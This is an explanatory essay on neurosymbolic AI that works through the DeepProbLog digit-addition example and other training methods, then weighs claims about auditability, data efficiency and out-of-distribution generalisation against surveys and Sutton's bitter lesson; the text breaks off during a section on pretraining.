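# Neurosymbolic AI: the case for human auditability, learning from little data and generalising beyond the training distribution

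## What a neurosymbolic system is and how it is trained

Neurosymbolic AI combines neural networks, which learn from examples, with explicit symbols and rules that people can read and write. Both parts contribute to the system's output. Typically, a network turns raw input such as an image into symbols, and a program or a set of logical rules derives an answer from those symbols.

The two parts come from rival traditions. Early AI programs, such as the conversation program ELIZA (1966), relied on rules that programmers wrote by hand. Sinha, Premsri and colleagues (2025), in *Neuro-Symbolic Frameworks*, say this approach declined because every task needed new handwritten rules, and because the programs ran slowly and struggled with messy real-world data. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, replaced it. Deep learning handles images and text well, but it needs a lot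 of data and its outputs are hard to explain. Work on combining the two approaches goes back to the 1990s, according to van Krieken (2024) in *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems*, though the field has only recently adopted deep learning methods.

Advocates claim the combination is easier for people to audit and extend, needs less training data, and keeps working on inputs unlike those in the training set. Researchers disagree about how to get these benefits. Some would build an explicit layer of rules into the system, while others expect networks to learn the reasoning by themselves. A third camp connects large pretrained models (general-purpose networks already trained on broad data) to ordinary programs and to proof checkers, which accept a formal proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

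### Networks, rules and the usual way to join them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A network for recognising handwritten digits takes in the pixels of an image and outputs ten probabilities, one per digit, that add up to one. To train it, a programmer supplies images labelled with the correct digits, and a loss function, a formula whose value is high when the network assigns low probability to the correct digit. The training procedure, gradient descent, calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower the loss, then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. Repeating this step many thousands of times produces a working digit recogniser.

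A symbolic rule such as "If there is a pedestrian or a red light, stop" has no adjustable numbers and needs no training data. A logic program combines such if-then rules with known facts. An interpreter derives whatever follows from them, but it cannot take pixels as input. Anyone who knows the notation can check the result.

*Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023), a paper on a programming language for neurosymbolic systems, illustrates the division of labour with a photograph of the formula 1 + 3/5. A neural network converts the picture into five symbols, and a conventional algorithm parses them and computes 1.6. The algorithm needs the network because it accepts only symbols, and without the algorithm the network would have to learn arithmetic from pictures.

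Most systems in this literature share that two-part design. The neural part, or concept extractor, turns the input into probabilities over concepts, which are named intermediate symbols such as "red light" or "digit 4". The symbolic part, or reasoning layer, derives the final answer from the concepts by stated rules. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) give a driving example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. The concept extractor assigns a probability of 0.9 to a red light and 0.2 to a pedestrian in a dashcam image, and the rule is that the car must stop if either is present. If the two are independent, the probability that neither is present is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the reasoning layer returns "stop" with probability 0.92.

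The term "neurosymbolic" also covers other designs. Van Krieken, for example, counts ChatGPT with its plugins as neurosymbolic because its network calls on calculators and databases. But the claims about auditability, learning from little data and generalising beyond the training distribution are clearest for the two-part design, and researchers have tested them most directly there.

Training the system would be routine if every image came with labels for its concepts. The concept extractor would be an ordinary classifier, and the rules could be added afterwards. But these labels are expensive because someone has to mark every pedestrian and traffic light by hand. Developers therefore usually rely on label-only training, in which the data contain the final answer ("stop") but no labels for the concepts. The network must then learn to recognise red lights from examples where they aren't labelled,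 using information that reaches it through the rules.

### Adding digits when only the sum is labelled

*DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018) introduced the standard illustration, a small arithmetic task. Each training example pairs two images of handwritten digits, from the widely used MNIST collection, with the digits' sum. For example, pictures of a 3 and a 5 come with the label 8, but neither picture has a label for its own digit.

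DeepProbLog is a logic programming language in which facts can carry probabilities and a neural network can supply them. The program for this task has two lines. One declares that a network assigns each image a probability for every digit from 0 to 9. The other defines addition:

`addition(A, B, S) :- digit(A, M), digit(B, N), S is M + N.`

The symbol `:-` means "if" and the commas mean "and". Images A and B have sum S if A shows the digit M, B shows the digit N, and S equals M + N. The arithmetic is built in, so only the digit recogniser has to learn. The experiments compared this system with a purely neural network that takes both images at once and picks one of the 19 possible sums. That network has to learn whatever it needs to know about addition from examples.

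Since the network is never certain, the system needs a way to get from probabilities over digits to probabilities over sums. The principle is to add up the probability of every combination of concepts that the rules map to the answer:

P(answer | input) = Σ P(concepts | input), summed over all concept combinations from which the rules derive the answer.

Suppose only the digits 0, 1 and 2 exist. For image A the network gives them probabilities 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and for image B 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The network handles the images separately, so the probability of a pair of digits is the product of the two entries:

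| | B shows 0 | B shows 1 | B shows 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shows 0 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| A shows 1 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| A shows 2 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

Two cells, 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, give a sum of 3, so P(sum = 3) = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.35 + 0.06 = 0.41. The same method gives 0.02 for a sum of 0, 0.17 for 1, 0.30 for 2 and 0.10 for 4, and the five probabilities add up to one. Treating the images as independent is a choice that suits this task. *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI* (Marra, Genevès and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a French research workshop in October 2026, lists the belief that concepts must be independent among the field's common misconceptions.

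Now suppose the label for this pair is 3. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the system gave to the correct sum, −ln 0.41 ≈ 0.89, and it would fall to zero if that probability reached one. The formula contains nothing but multiplication and addition, so calculus applies to it. Raising the probability that A shows a 1 raises P(sum = 3) at a rate of 0.5, the probability that B shows the matching 2. Raising the probability that A shows a 2 raises it at a rate of 0.3. Raising the probability that A shows a 0 does nothing, because no digit in this little world makes 0 up to 3. The chain rule of calculus then carries these rates back into the network:

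change in loss per parameter = (change in loss per unit of P) × Σ (change in P per digit probability) × (change in digit probability per parameter).

The logic program supplies the middle factor and standard deep-learning software supplies the last. Manhaeve and colleagues say that each side is a black box to the other.

Given that the sum is 3, the reading "1 and 2" accounts for 0.35 of the 0.41, or 85%, and "2 and 1" for the remaining 15%. The gradient descent step for image A is the same one that ordinary training would take if a human annotator had labelled the image "85% a 1, 15% a 2, certainly not a 0". The network had assigned 70% to 1, 20% to 2 and 10% to 0, so the step raises the probability of 1 and lowers the other two, even though no one labelled the image. Marra and colleagues describe a recent training method based on this equivalence, in which the rules produce these soft labels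 and the gradient passes only through the network.

A single pair labelled 3 doesn't show which image is the 1 and which is the 2. Many pairs together can resolve this, because the same network classifies every image. A sum of 0 requires two 0s, and a sum of 4 requires two 2s. Once the network recognises 0s and 2s, it can use a pair labelled 3 that contains a 2 to learn that the other image is a 1. This deduction works only if the training set contains the necessary pairs. If it doesn't, the network can learn a reasoning shortcut, in which it applies correct rules to concepts with the wrong meanings and still gets correct answers.

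Training can also adjust numbers in the program itself. In *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog*, Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues (2019) replaced a fraction of the labels with random numbers between 0 and 18 and added a rule to the program that allowed any given label to be random, with an unknown probability. An explicit program lets the programmer add such knowledge about the data as a rule. The probability was learned together with the digit recogniser. The estimate was 0.212 with 20% random labels and 0.803 with 80%. In the 80% case, the system with the extra rule got 73% of clean test sums right, against 46% for the same system without the rule and 9% for the purely neural network.

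The full task has 100 digit combinations per pair of images, and the number grows exponentially with the number of digits, so exact reasoning takes a lot of computation on larger problems. DeepProbLog reduces the computation by first discarding combinations that cannot produce the answer in question. It then compiles the rest into an arithmetic circuit, a compact diagram of the calculation that replaces every "and" with a multiplication and every "or" with an addition. Scallop can reduce the computation further by keeping only the most probable derivations. If it kept only one, it would score the sum of 3 at 0.35 instead of 0.41.

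### Three other ways to train with rules

Semantic loss uses the rules as a penalty during training. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) defines it as the negative logarithm of the probability that outputs drawn at random from the network's own probabilities would satisfy the rules. The programmer multiplies this by a chosen weight and adds it to the usual loss. In the digit task, one network would output the two digits and, separately, the sum. With the label 3, the penalty would be −ln 0.41, as in DeepProbLog, and Marconato and colleagues note that the two methods have the same effect on the concept extractor if training reaches the optimum. After training, however, semantic loss no longer applies the rules, and the network's own output for the sum is the answer, so it can return the digits 1 and 2 with the sum 4. How often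 the output breaks the rules depends on the task. When Xu and colleagues trained a network to mark the shortest route through a small grid with some connections missing, the penalty raised the share of test cases with a valid route from 7% to 70%. When the task was to rank four kinds of sushi by a person's taste, it raised the share with a proper ranking from 3% to 55%. These are large gains, but the output still broke the rules in 30% and 45% of cases, though the constraints were deliberately hard and the networks simple.

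Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, which replaces true and false with degrees of truth between 0 and 1. *Logic Tensor Networks* (Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2020) recommends computing "not a" as 1 − a, "a and b" as ab, "a or b" as a + b − ab, and "if a then b" as 1 − a + ab. "For all" and "there exists" become averages that lean towards the lowest and the highest value respectively. A network outputs the degree of truth of each basic statement, such as "this image shows a 2" or, in the loan data of *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks* (2026), "this application was approved". Training maximises the overall degree to which the rules hold. For the two images above, "A is 1 and B is 2, or A is 2 and B is 1" has the truth value 0.35 + 0.06 − 0.35 × 0.06 = 0.389. This is slightly less than the probability of 0.41 because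 the fuzzy "or" ignores the fact that the two readings exclude each other. If the programmer instead writes "there exists a pair of digits that adds up to 3" and averages over the two matching pairs with a typical setting, the value is about 0.25. Marconato and colleagues criticise the method because two ways of writing the same rule can train the network differently, and because on some problems the best fuzzy score corresponds to no proper true-or-false solution. An advantage of the method is that it does not need to sum over all combinations of concepts.

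Abductive learning uses abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to something that would explain it. *Tunneling Neural Perception and Logic Reasoning through Abductive Learning* (2018), an early paper on the method, takes its inspiration from the trial and error by which the scholar Bowditch deciphered Mayan hieroglyphs. The system takes the network's most probable concepts and checks whether the rules derive the known answer from them. If they do not, it looks for the smallest change to the concepts that would make them do so. In the example, the network's best guess is 1 and 2. If the label were 2, that guess would be wrong, and changing a single digit would give two candidates, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1. The network gives the first a probability of 0.05 and the second 0.21, so a system that breaks ties by probability picks 1 + 1. It then trains the network as if a person had labelled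 both images "1". These inferred labels are called pseudo-labels. The reasoning layer can be any program, since no gradient passes through it. However, the system commits itself to one explanation, while DeepProbLog would divide the probability among all of them, here 70% on 1 + 1 and the rest on 0 + 2 and 2 + 0. *Curriculum Abductive Learning* (2025) describes the result as a vicious cycle, in which a wrong pseudo-label teaches the network an error that makes the same wrong pseudo-label more likely next time. The risk is greater if the system must also find the rule. *Abductive Knowledge Induction From Raw Data* (2020) gives an example in which three images show 1, 2 and 3, the label is 6 and the right rule is to add. If a poorly trained network reads the images as 2, 2 and 3, the system can arrive at 6 by multiplying the last two.

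### Which designs enforce the rules in use

The designs agree when the network is completely certain of its concepts and those concepts fit the rules. For example, if the task is addition and the network identifies a 2 and a 3 with certainty, every design outputs 5. The designs differ when the network is uncertain, and in what remains of the rules after training. The comparison below follows Marconato and colleagues' account.

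| Design | What the rules do in training | How the trained system answers | Can the answer break the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | Pass information from the answer to the concepts | Picks the most probable answer under the rules | No |
| Semantic loss | Add a penalty | Uses the network's output directly | Yes |
| Logic Tensor Networks | Supply a fuzzy score to maximise | Takes the likeliest concepts, then the answer that fits the rules best | Sometimes, if those concepts already conflict with the rules |
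| Abductive learning | Correct the concepts | Applies the rules to the predicted concepts | No |

Marra and colleagues distinguish encouraging compliance from enforcing it. A penalty during training allows compliance to be traded off against other objectives, and good behaviour on the training data does not guarantee compliance on the next input. A layer that is present during use can check an output, repair it or reject it. This difference matters for safety. It also explains why a semantic-loss network offers no chain of reasoning to inspect, since it has no reasoning layer when it answers.

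Enforcement guarantees only that the answer fits the rules and the concepts the network predicted, which is what the "No" in the table means. Those concepts can be wrong. If a car's concept extractor misses a pedestrian, the car will drive on without breaking its rule about pedestrians.

### The claims in testable form

Marra and colleagues, who work in the field, describe the claims that neurosymbolic systems need less data and generalise better as hypotheses. They are more careful than advocates, who often present the benefits of these systems as consequences of the design. Testing the hypotheses requires knowing what would count as failure.

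A neurosymbolic system is human-auditable if a person who can see its concepts and rules can find the source of a wrong answer more reliably, or faster, than a person who has only a neural network and the usual tools for explaining it. This requires a faithful explanation, meaning one that shows the computation that actually produced the answer. For the digit pair above, such an explanation would list both readings behind the answer 3, with their shares of 0.35 and 0.06. It would be faithful to the arithmetic but would not explain why the network read the first image as a 1, a gap that Marra and colleagues acknowledge. Auditors also need sound grounding, the link between a symbol and the thing in the world it is supposed to stand for. Advocates usually mention extensibility alongside auditability, but it is tested separately, by editing or adding a rule and checking that the system then behaves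 as intended without retraining.

Data efficiency is the number of training examples a system needs to reach a given accuracy. Proponents claim that a neurosymbolic system needs fewer than a neural network on the same task because its rules already exclude most of the wrong solutions. A fair comparison gives both systems the same kind of labels and the same prior training, since a digit recogniser that has already seen labelled digits has an advantage unrelated to its rules. The comparison should also include the cost of writing the rules. Addition takes one line, but the rules for reading a medical scan might take experts months, and their wages could cancel out the savings from labelling fewer scans.

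The claim about generalisation concerns out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which differ systematically from the training data. The test is how much accuracy a system loses between test data resembling the training data and OOD data, compared with a neural network that did equally well on the former. Inputs can be OOD in quite different ways, and a system can handle one kind of change but fail on another.

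In an input shift, the rules and concepts stay the same and only the appearance of the inputs changes, through noise, blur or a new camera. A system trained on clean scans of digits might have to add digits from blurred phone pictures. The shift causes errors in the concept extractor, before any rule applies, so there is no obvious reason for a reasoning layer to help much.

In a compositional shift, the test data combines familiar parts in new or longer ways. For example, a system might be trained to add pairs of single digits and then tested on four-digit numbers. The argument for explicit rules is most natural here, because each digit image looks like the training images and a correct rule for addition covers numbers of any length. Small recognition errors still accumulate, so a recogniser that is right on 99% of digits reads all eight digits of two four-digit numbers correctly only about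 92% of the time.

A rule change keeps the concepts but replaces the rules. For example, if someone changes the plus sign in the program to a multiplication sign, images of a 5 and a 7 should yield 35. If the digit recogniser has learned what the digits are, the system needs no other change. The network that chooses among 19 sums has no output for 35 and no rule to edit, so its owner has to collect new examples and retrain it.

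## The case for an explicit reasoning layer

Some researchers want the finished system to keep explicit rules that people can read and a program can run, however capable neural networks become. In *Neurosymbolic AI*, d'Avila Garcez and Lamb (2020) endorse the view that an explainable and trustworthy AI system needs a sound reasoning layer alongside deep learning, meaning one that derives only what follows from its premises. If someone discovered that a complicated network was only adding two handwritten digits, or returning its input unchanged, they would probably want that calculation to be exact and to work for every number, which a one-line program achieves.

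There are separate arguments that an explicit reasoning layer leads to auditability, data efficiency and generalisation beyond the training distribution. Each argument has its own premises, so a reader can accept one and reject the others.

### Tracing a wrong answer to its source

Suppose a driverless car brakes on an empty road. If the car has a reasoning layer, an engineer can look up the concepts behind the decision and find, say, a probability of 0.9 for a red light. If the video shows no red light, the concept extractor made the mistake and needs more training on scenes like this one. If the concepts were right, the rule is at fault and the engineer can rewrite it. A purely neural system doesn't have a list of concepts to check or a rule to rewrite.

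The argument needs four premises:

1. The rules and concepts that the engineer reads are the ones that produced the decision.
2. The concept called "red light" responds to red lights, and not to something that often accompanies them.
3. The derivation is short enough for a person to follow.
4. Editing a rule changes the behaviour that the rule describes and leaves the rest alone.

The design secures the first premise, as long as the layer still runs when the system answers. The other premises depend on the training, the size of the problem and how the rules interact. Marra and colleagues accept that such systems are typically interpretable by design, but only where the reasoning has bounded complexity and the concepts mean the same thing in the neural and symbolic parts. A user can then see which symbols led to an answer, correct a wrong one, and perhaps retrain the network so it doesn't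 repeat the mistake.

Marra and colleagues also recommend symbolic solvers because these can reason over millions of variables, which no human can do. A computer can check a derivation of that size, but an auditor can't read it. A designer who uses the solver's full power therefore loses some of the auditability that was a reason for having a symbolic layer.

An editable layer also lets experts add what they know. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) list the difficulty of adding expert knowledge as one of six limitations of purely neural models. The other five are weak multi-step reasoning, the need for large amounts of data, opacity, outputs that violate known constraints, and poor performance when conditions drift from the training data. The list covers all three of the advocates' claims, and Belle and Marcus see neurosymbolic AI as a response to all six limitations.

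### Leaving less to learn

Training a network amounts to choosing, from a huge number of possible functions, one that fits the examples. A rule rules out most of these functions before training. In the digit task, suppose that the network already recognises digits and only has to learn the sum of each of the 100 ordered pairs. With 19 possible sums for each pair, there are 19¹⁰⁰ possible tables of sums, a number with 128 digits, and only one of these tables satisfies the addition rule.

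A learner with no preference among these tables would have to see almost every pair, because the sum of an unseen pair could be anything. If the pairs come up at random, it takes about 290 examples on average to see 95 of the 100. For pairs of two-digit numbers, it takes about 24,000 examples to see 95% of them. The addition rule covers all of these pairs without getting any longer. Real networks favour some tables over others, so they may need far fewer examples, and we need experiments to measure how many examples the rule would save.

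The saving also depends on the rule being true. Marra and colleagues warn that incorrect or overly restrictive constraints can make a system worse. If the training sums came from a twelve-hour clock, on which 9 + 5 makes 2, the ordinary addition rule would exclude the correct table, however much data the system had. The rule must also contain something that the network would otherwise have to learn. The addition rule doesn't specify what a handwritten 7 looks like, so the network still needs images to learn that.

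*Neurosymbolic AI as an antithesis to scaling laws* (Velasquez, Bhatt and colleagues, 2025) turns this into an argument about cost. Scaling laws describe how models improve as developers add parameters, data and computing power. The article cites an estimate of $191 million for training Google's Gemini Ultra, more than researchers outside the large technology companies can afford. It compares AI with computer chips. For decades the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years, but the power needed per unit of area stayed roughly constant because each transistor used less voltage and current. AI has had no such counterbalance, and the article proposes symbolic knowledge as one.

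Velasquez and colleagues expect rules to reduce the data a network needs because a few rules can be combined to cover a vast range of situations, much as a limited vocabulary and a grammar cover an unlimited number of sentences. Someone learning to drive starts with rules such as "stop when the light is red", which keep the learner safe until practice makes the skill automatic. In the same way, rules would start a network near a good solution, and training would then refine it. They also sketch a procedure that alternates between training a small network by gradient descent, where the loss changes smoothly, and symbolic reasoning, where the loss changes too sharply for gradient descent.

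That procedure is a proposal, and the savings they cite come from other designs, including networks with the equations of physics built in and small language models that learned from large ones. They acknowledge that someone has to pay to train a large model before it can be shrunk.

Velasquez and colleagues also reply to "the bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument that general methods with more computing power have consistently beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Their counterexample is AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. It first learned from 987,000 replays of games by strong human players, and a version without the human strategies did much worse. But replays are data, so the example supports learning from people more than writing rules. Velasquez and colleagues concede that AlphaStar might have found the best strategies alone with enough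 training, and they call their approach complementary to scaling.

### Covering cases that nobody has seen

A rule containing a variable applies to every value of that variable. *Neurosymbolic AI* (d'Avila Garcez, 2025) illustrates this with the relation "greater than". A network learns from pictures which of two towers of blocks is taller. A program then extracts a rule from the trained network that, for any X, Y and Z, if X exceeds Y and Y exceeds Z, then X exceeds Z. The rule applies to any number of towers of any height. It would also apply to handwritten digits, where nothing in the picture of a 7 indicates that it is more than a 3. The system would then have less to learn about the digits because it could reuse what it learned from the blocks.

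He also argues that errors accumulate over long chains of reasoning. To find the mother of the singer of "Superstition", a system must identify Stevie Wonder and then find his mother. If a network gets each such step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without error about 60% of the time, and fifty steps about 8% of the time. Exact rules add no error, so a conclusion fifty steps away is as reliable as the fact at the start.

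This works only if the rules are exactly true. Rules about the everyday world usually have exceptions, and d'Avila Garcez suggests attaching confidence values to such rules. Assuming independence again, ten rules that each hold in 95% of cases bring the reliability back down to 60%.

The argument also assumes that the concept extractor still recognises the parts when they appear in new combinations, and that the rule is still true for those combinations. Logic doesn't guarantee either. A system trained on single digits could extract the rule "every number is less than ten", which fits all of its data but is false for twelve. People know independently of the training data that addition and "greater than" work for all numbers, so they can trust those rules far beyond it. They have no such grounds for trusting a rule that a program has extracted from a network.

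The usual check on an extracted rule is its fidelity, or how closely it reproduces the network's behaviour. D'Avila Garcez says that extrapolation requires such a measure, but fidelity compares the rule with the network, not with the world. If the network is wrong about very tall towers, a rule that matches it perfectly will be wrong too.

### Where the advocates differ

Researchers disagree about where the rules come from. In the digit task, a programmer writes them. Most tasks have no ready-made rules, so d'Avila Garcez proposes getting them from the network itself in a repeating cycle. The developer trains a network on some data, extracts rules from part of the network, reasons with them, puts the corrected knowledge back and trains again. D'Avila Garcez expects the need for data to fall over time, as rules from one task help with the next.

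People can intervene at each turn of this cycle. For example, a doctor shown an extracted rule that certain readings imply a diagnosis could ask for the smallest change in the readings that would lower the probability of the diagnosis below 0.5. The method for revising models that he developed with Wagner works along these lines. In his article, he calls extraction the main bottleneck and a daunting task, "if not impossible", for networks as large as language models. He also offers no guarantee that repeating the cycle will bring the rules closer to the truth.

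The cycle weakens the first premise of the auditability argument. Once the knowledge is back in the network, the network may produce the answers, and the rules the auditor reads then only approximate it. In DeepProbLog, by contrast, the rules the auditor reads are part of the calculation. d'Avila Garcez and Lamb count both arrangements as neurosymbolic. They distinguish integrated systems, which translate logic into a network and back, from hybrid systems, in which separate neural and symbolic modules communicate, and say that someone with a specific problem to solve may prefer a hybrid system.

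The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wants much more than a layer of rules, and by his standard a program that adds two digits is only a small beginning. He debated the question in 2019 with Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who has proposed ways for networks to learn causal relationships and modular structure. Marcus was sympathetic to these ideas but doubted that they would be enough. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), in a passage that d'Avila Garcez and Lamb quote, he calls for systems that can "routinely acquire, represent, and manipulate abstract knowledge" and use it to build and update internal models of the external world.

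By April 2026 Marcus thought the field had taken the first of the four steps in his programme. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he presents Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, as a vindication. Leaked source code showed that the agent wraps its language model in conventional code, including a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points and 12 levels of nested conditions. He concludes that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling.

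The leak doesn't establish that. To separate the effect of the code from that of the model, someone would have to test the same code with weaker and stronger models, and the same model with and without the code. Claude Code is also a poor example of auditability, because Marcus himself calls its symbolic part a mess and few people could follow conditions nested twelve deep.

In a more guarded paper, he and Belle argue that neurosymbolic AI is probably necessary for progress, because reliable answers about the world require a model of the world, but not sufficient. They also acknowledge that a network may learn properties other than those its designers intended. They base the case for necessity partly on studies from 2022 and 2025 in which language models failed at planning and carrying out exact procedures. Velasquez and colleagues rely on similar studies from 2023 and 2024. Developers have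 since replaced the models in those studies, so these failures can't settle whether networks need an explicit layer.

### The conditions in the CNRS workshop paper

Marra and colleagues, who met at a workshop of the CNRS, the French national research organisation, attach conditions to each benefit.

| Benefit | What Marra and colleagues claim | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Auditability | The systems are typically interpretable by design | The reasoning has bounded complexity, and concepts mean the same to the network and to people |
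| Less data | Rules could allow smaller models that need fewer examples (a hypothesis) | The rules are correct and not too restrictive |
| OOD generalisation | Explicit rules and reusable parts could help with new combinations of familiar elements (a hypothesis) | The encoded knowledge is still valid in the new setting |
| Safety | A symbolic layer can check, repair or block outputs | The formal requirement captures what the user wants, and assumptions about perception and the environment hold |

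Proponents have particular uses in mind for data efficiency, such as applications that don't need a full pretrained model, or small models that learn from larger ones. For generalisation beyond the training distribution, they cite encouraging results on sorting, longer additions and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. These tasks all have exact rules that stay the same as the problem grows, so they are the most favourable cases for the argument.

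They stress the condition about shared meanings most. In their example, a network labels three images of digits, and training requires only that the first two labels add up to the third. This rule is correct, but the network can satisfy it by labelling every image 0, since 0 + 0 = 0. It would then have learned nothing about digits, and its symbols would be useless.

Safety guarantees have a similar weakness. A shield is a program that blocks an agent's unsafe actions during training and in use. It guarantees only that the agent meets a written specification, and only if the assumptions about what the agent perceives hold. When perception is uncertain, the designers may have to settle for a probabilistic guarantee. Looking further ahead can also require much more computation.

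Computation limits the other benefits too. DeepProbLog uses arithmetic circuits to reduce the computation needed for exact reasoning, but these circuits can grow exponentially. Marra and colleagues reject the conclusion that neurosymbolic systems can't scale, citing work on protein design in which approximate training handled several thousand interacting amino acids at once. But approximation can reduce accuracy or weaken the guarantees, so a large system may not keep all the advantages of a small one.

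### How often researchers have tested the claims

Advocates tend to present the benefits together, but few research papers address all of them. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (Saker, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) collected 43 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2011 and 2020. Of these, 25 addressed interpretability, 8 addressed out-of-distribution inputs, 7 addressed learning from small data and 2 addressed recovery from errors. Only one paper, about learning programs from videos, addressed all of the first three topics, and 15 papers addressed none of the four.

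Even these figures overstate how much testing took place, because Saker and colleagues usually classified a paper by how its authors presented it. For example, the 25 interpretability papers include Xu and colleagues' paper on semantic loss, a method that leaves no reasoning layer to inspect after training. The survey concludes that neurosymbolic systems often still lack the benefits they should have in principle.

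A year later, Hamilton, Nayak and colleagues (2022), in *Is Neuro-Symbolic AI Meeting its Promise in Natural Language Processing?*, reviewed 59 studies of systems that work with text. They recorded which of five goals each study reported achieving: interpretability, out-of-distribution generalisation, less training data, reasoning, and transfer to new domains. Their short answer to the title's question was "we are not there yet".

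| Benefit | Papers addressing it, of 43 (Saker and colleagues) | Studies reporting it, of 59 (Hamilton and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 25 (58%) | 20 (34%) |
| OOD generalisation | 8 (19%) | 15 (25%) |
| Less training data | 7 (16%) | 15 (25%) |

Five of the 59 studies reported all three of these benefits, and 12 reported none of the five goals. Transfer to new domains was the rarest goal, reported by 12 studies. Hamilton and colleagues note that explicit reasoning often still requires handwritten rules for one domain, which makes a system hard to move to another.

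The review offers some support for keeping the rules explicit. Studies that applied rules or logic during or after training reported meeting 38% of the goals they could have met, compared with 29% for studies that converted the rules into a network's internal representations before training. The difference is small, and the groups are dissimilar. Researchers judged their own success, and nearly every study used a different dataset, so Hamilton and colleagues couldn't compare performance. More than 80% of the studies didn't provide source code or details of the computing environment, which makes the results hard to reproduce.

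Hamilton and colleagues also expected systems to achieve the other goals through reasoning, but the studies didn't support this. Of the 34 studies that reported reasoning, 13 reported none of the other goals. This is a problem for the advocates because all three of their arguments treat the benefits as consequences of the reasoning layer. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that the systems may have implemented the wrong kind of reasoning, or that the approach may be sound in theory but the technology immature.

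The largest of the three reviews, *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, July 2026), covers 273 studies, published between January 2017 and June 2025, that use symbols to explain or constrain deep networks. Of these, 79 extract symbolic knowledge from trained networks, 71 inject it during training and 123 describe hybrids with symbolic reasoning built into their design. Papers on the hybrids report gains in data efficiency and in how well people can trace the reasoning. However, the studies evaluated their systems in very different ways, and few involved human participants.

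The lack of participants matters most for auditability, because auditability is a claim about what people can do. Stan and colleagues recommend user studies or tests designed around auditors wherever the stakes are high.

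## The case for letting networks learn the reasoning

Other researchers expect networks to learn reasoning from data, and think that rules written by people will eventually hold AI systems back. Their main evidence is the 70 years of AI research that Sutton (2019) reviewed in *The Bitter Lesson*. The essay, which Velasquez and colleagues tried to answer, argues for relying on computation over built-in knowledge.

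### Sutton's examples and the replies

The chess computer that defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on a massive search through possible moves. This dismayed most computer-chess researchers, who had been trying to program in human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, programs that combined search with learning from self-play made years of work on encoding human knowledge of Go irrelevant. In a speech recognition contest in the 1970s, statistical methods beat systems that contained facts about words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn their own features replaced methods that looked for edges and other shapes chosen by researchers.

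Sutton sees a pattern in these cases. Researchers build in what they know, which is satisfying and helps at first. Progress then levels off, and a method based on search or learning eventually overtakes theirs by using more computation. Researchers keep making this mistake because a typical project is too short for the falling price of computation to matter much. Sutton also thinks that the world is too complex to write down, so researchers should build in ways of discovering things rather than what people have already discovered.

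Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* describes the Cyc project, which the computer scientist Doug Lenat began in 1984 to encode common sense as logical statements, such as "people love their children". Cyc now has more than 25 million of them. But not everyone loves their children, and most everyday rules have similar exceptions. The MIT roboticist Leslie Kaelbling, who uses symbolic methods where they help, calls the attempt to turn common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

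The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days in *A Better Lesson*, arguing that successful networks contain a lot of human design. A convolutional network, for example, applies the same small pattern detectors at every position in an image, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like in each corner. People chose that structure. They also choose and label the training data, which Brooks sees as another way of putting knowledge into the system. He wants comparisons to count everything a system requires, including human ingenuity and electricity.

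This shows that learning systems still contain some human knowledge, but Sutton's argument allows for that. He mentions convolution in his essay as one of the few things that modern vision networks build in. The disagreement is about how much to build in, and a general assumption about images is much less than 25 million statements about daily life.

Other critics point to hybrids. Stockfish, the best chess program, combines a neural network with a symbolic tree of legal moves, and AlphaGo used networks to decide which branches of such a tree to explore. These programs fit Sutton's account better than the critics suggest, because search is one of the two methods he recommends. But they show that his lesson isn't an argument against all symbols. The rules of chess define the problem, while advice such as "control the centre" is a human theory about how to solve it, and Sutton's examples mostly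 concern such theories. The addition rule in the digit task defines the problem, so the bitter lesson gives little reason to remove it. The lesson is a much stronger argument against a decision tree that identifies plants by the shape of their leaves.

Sutton draws a broader conclusion, telling *Nature*, which first published the *Scientific American* article, that adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element to today's AI is "probably a mistake". But he only partly agrees with people who expect language models to learn everything. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he says that general methods have "totally won" the old argument with symbolic AI. He also says that language models are a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, because they learn from text that people wrote, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake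 them. He calls the bitter lesson an observation about one 70-year period that need not hold for the next.

### Learning from a prompt, and from nearly everything

Pretraining is another way to get a network to do a new task from only a few examples. A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a huge body of text. A user can then put a few worked examples of a new task in the prompt, and the model continues the pattern. Its parameters don't change, because the examples are only part of the input. The model uses what it learned from its training text about how similar patterns usually continue.

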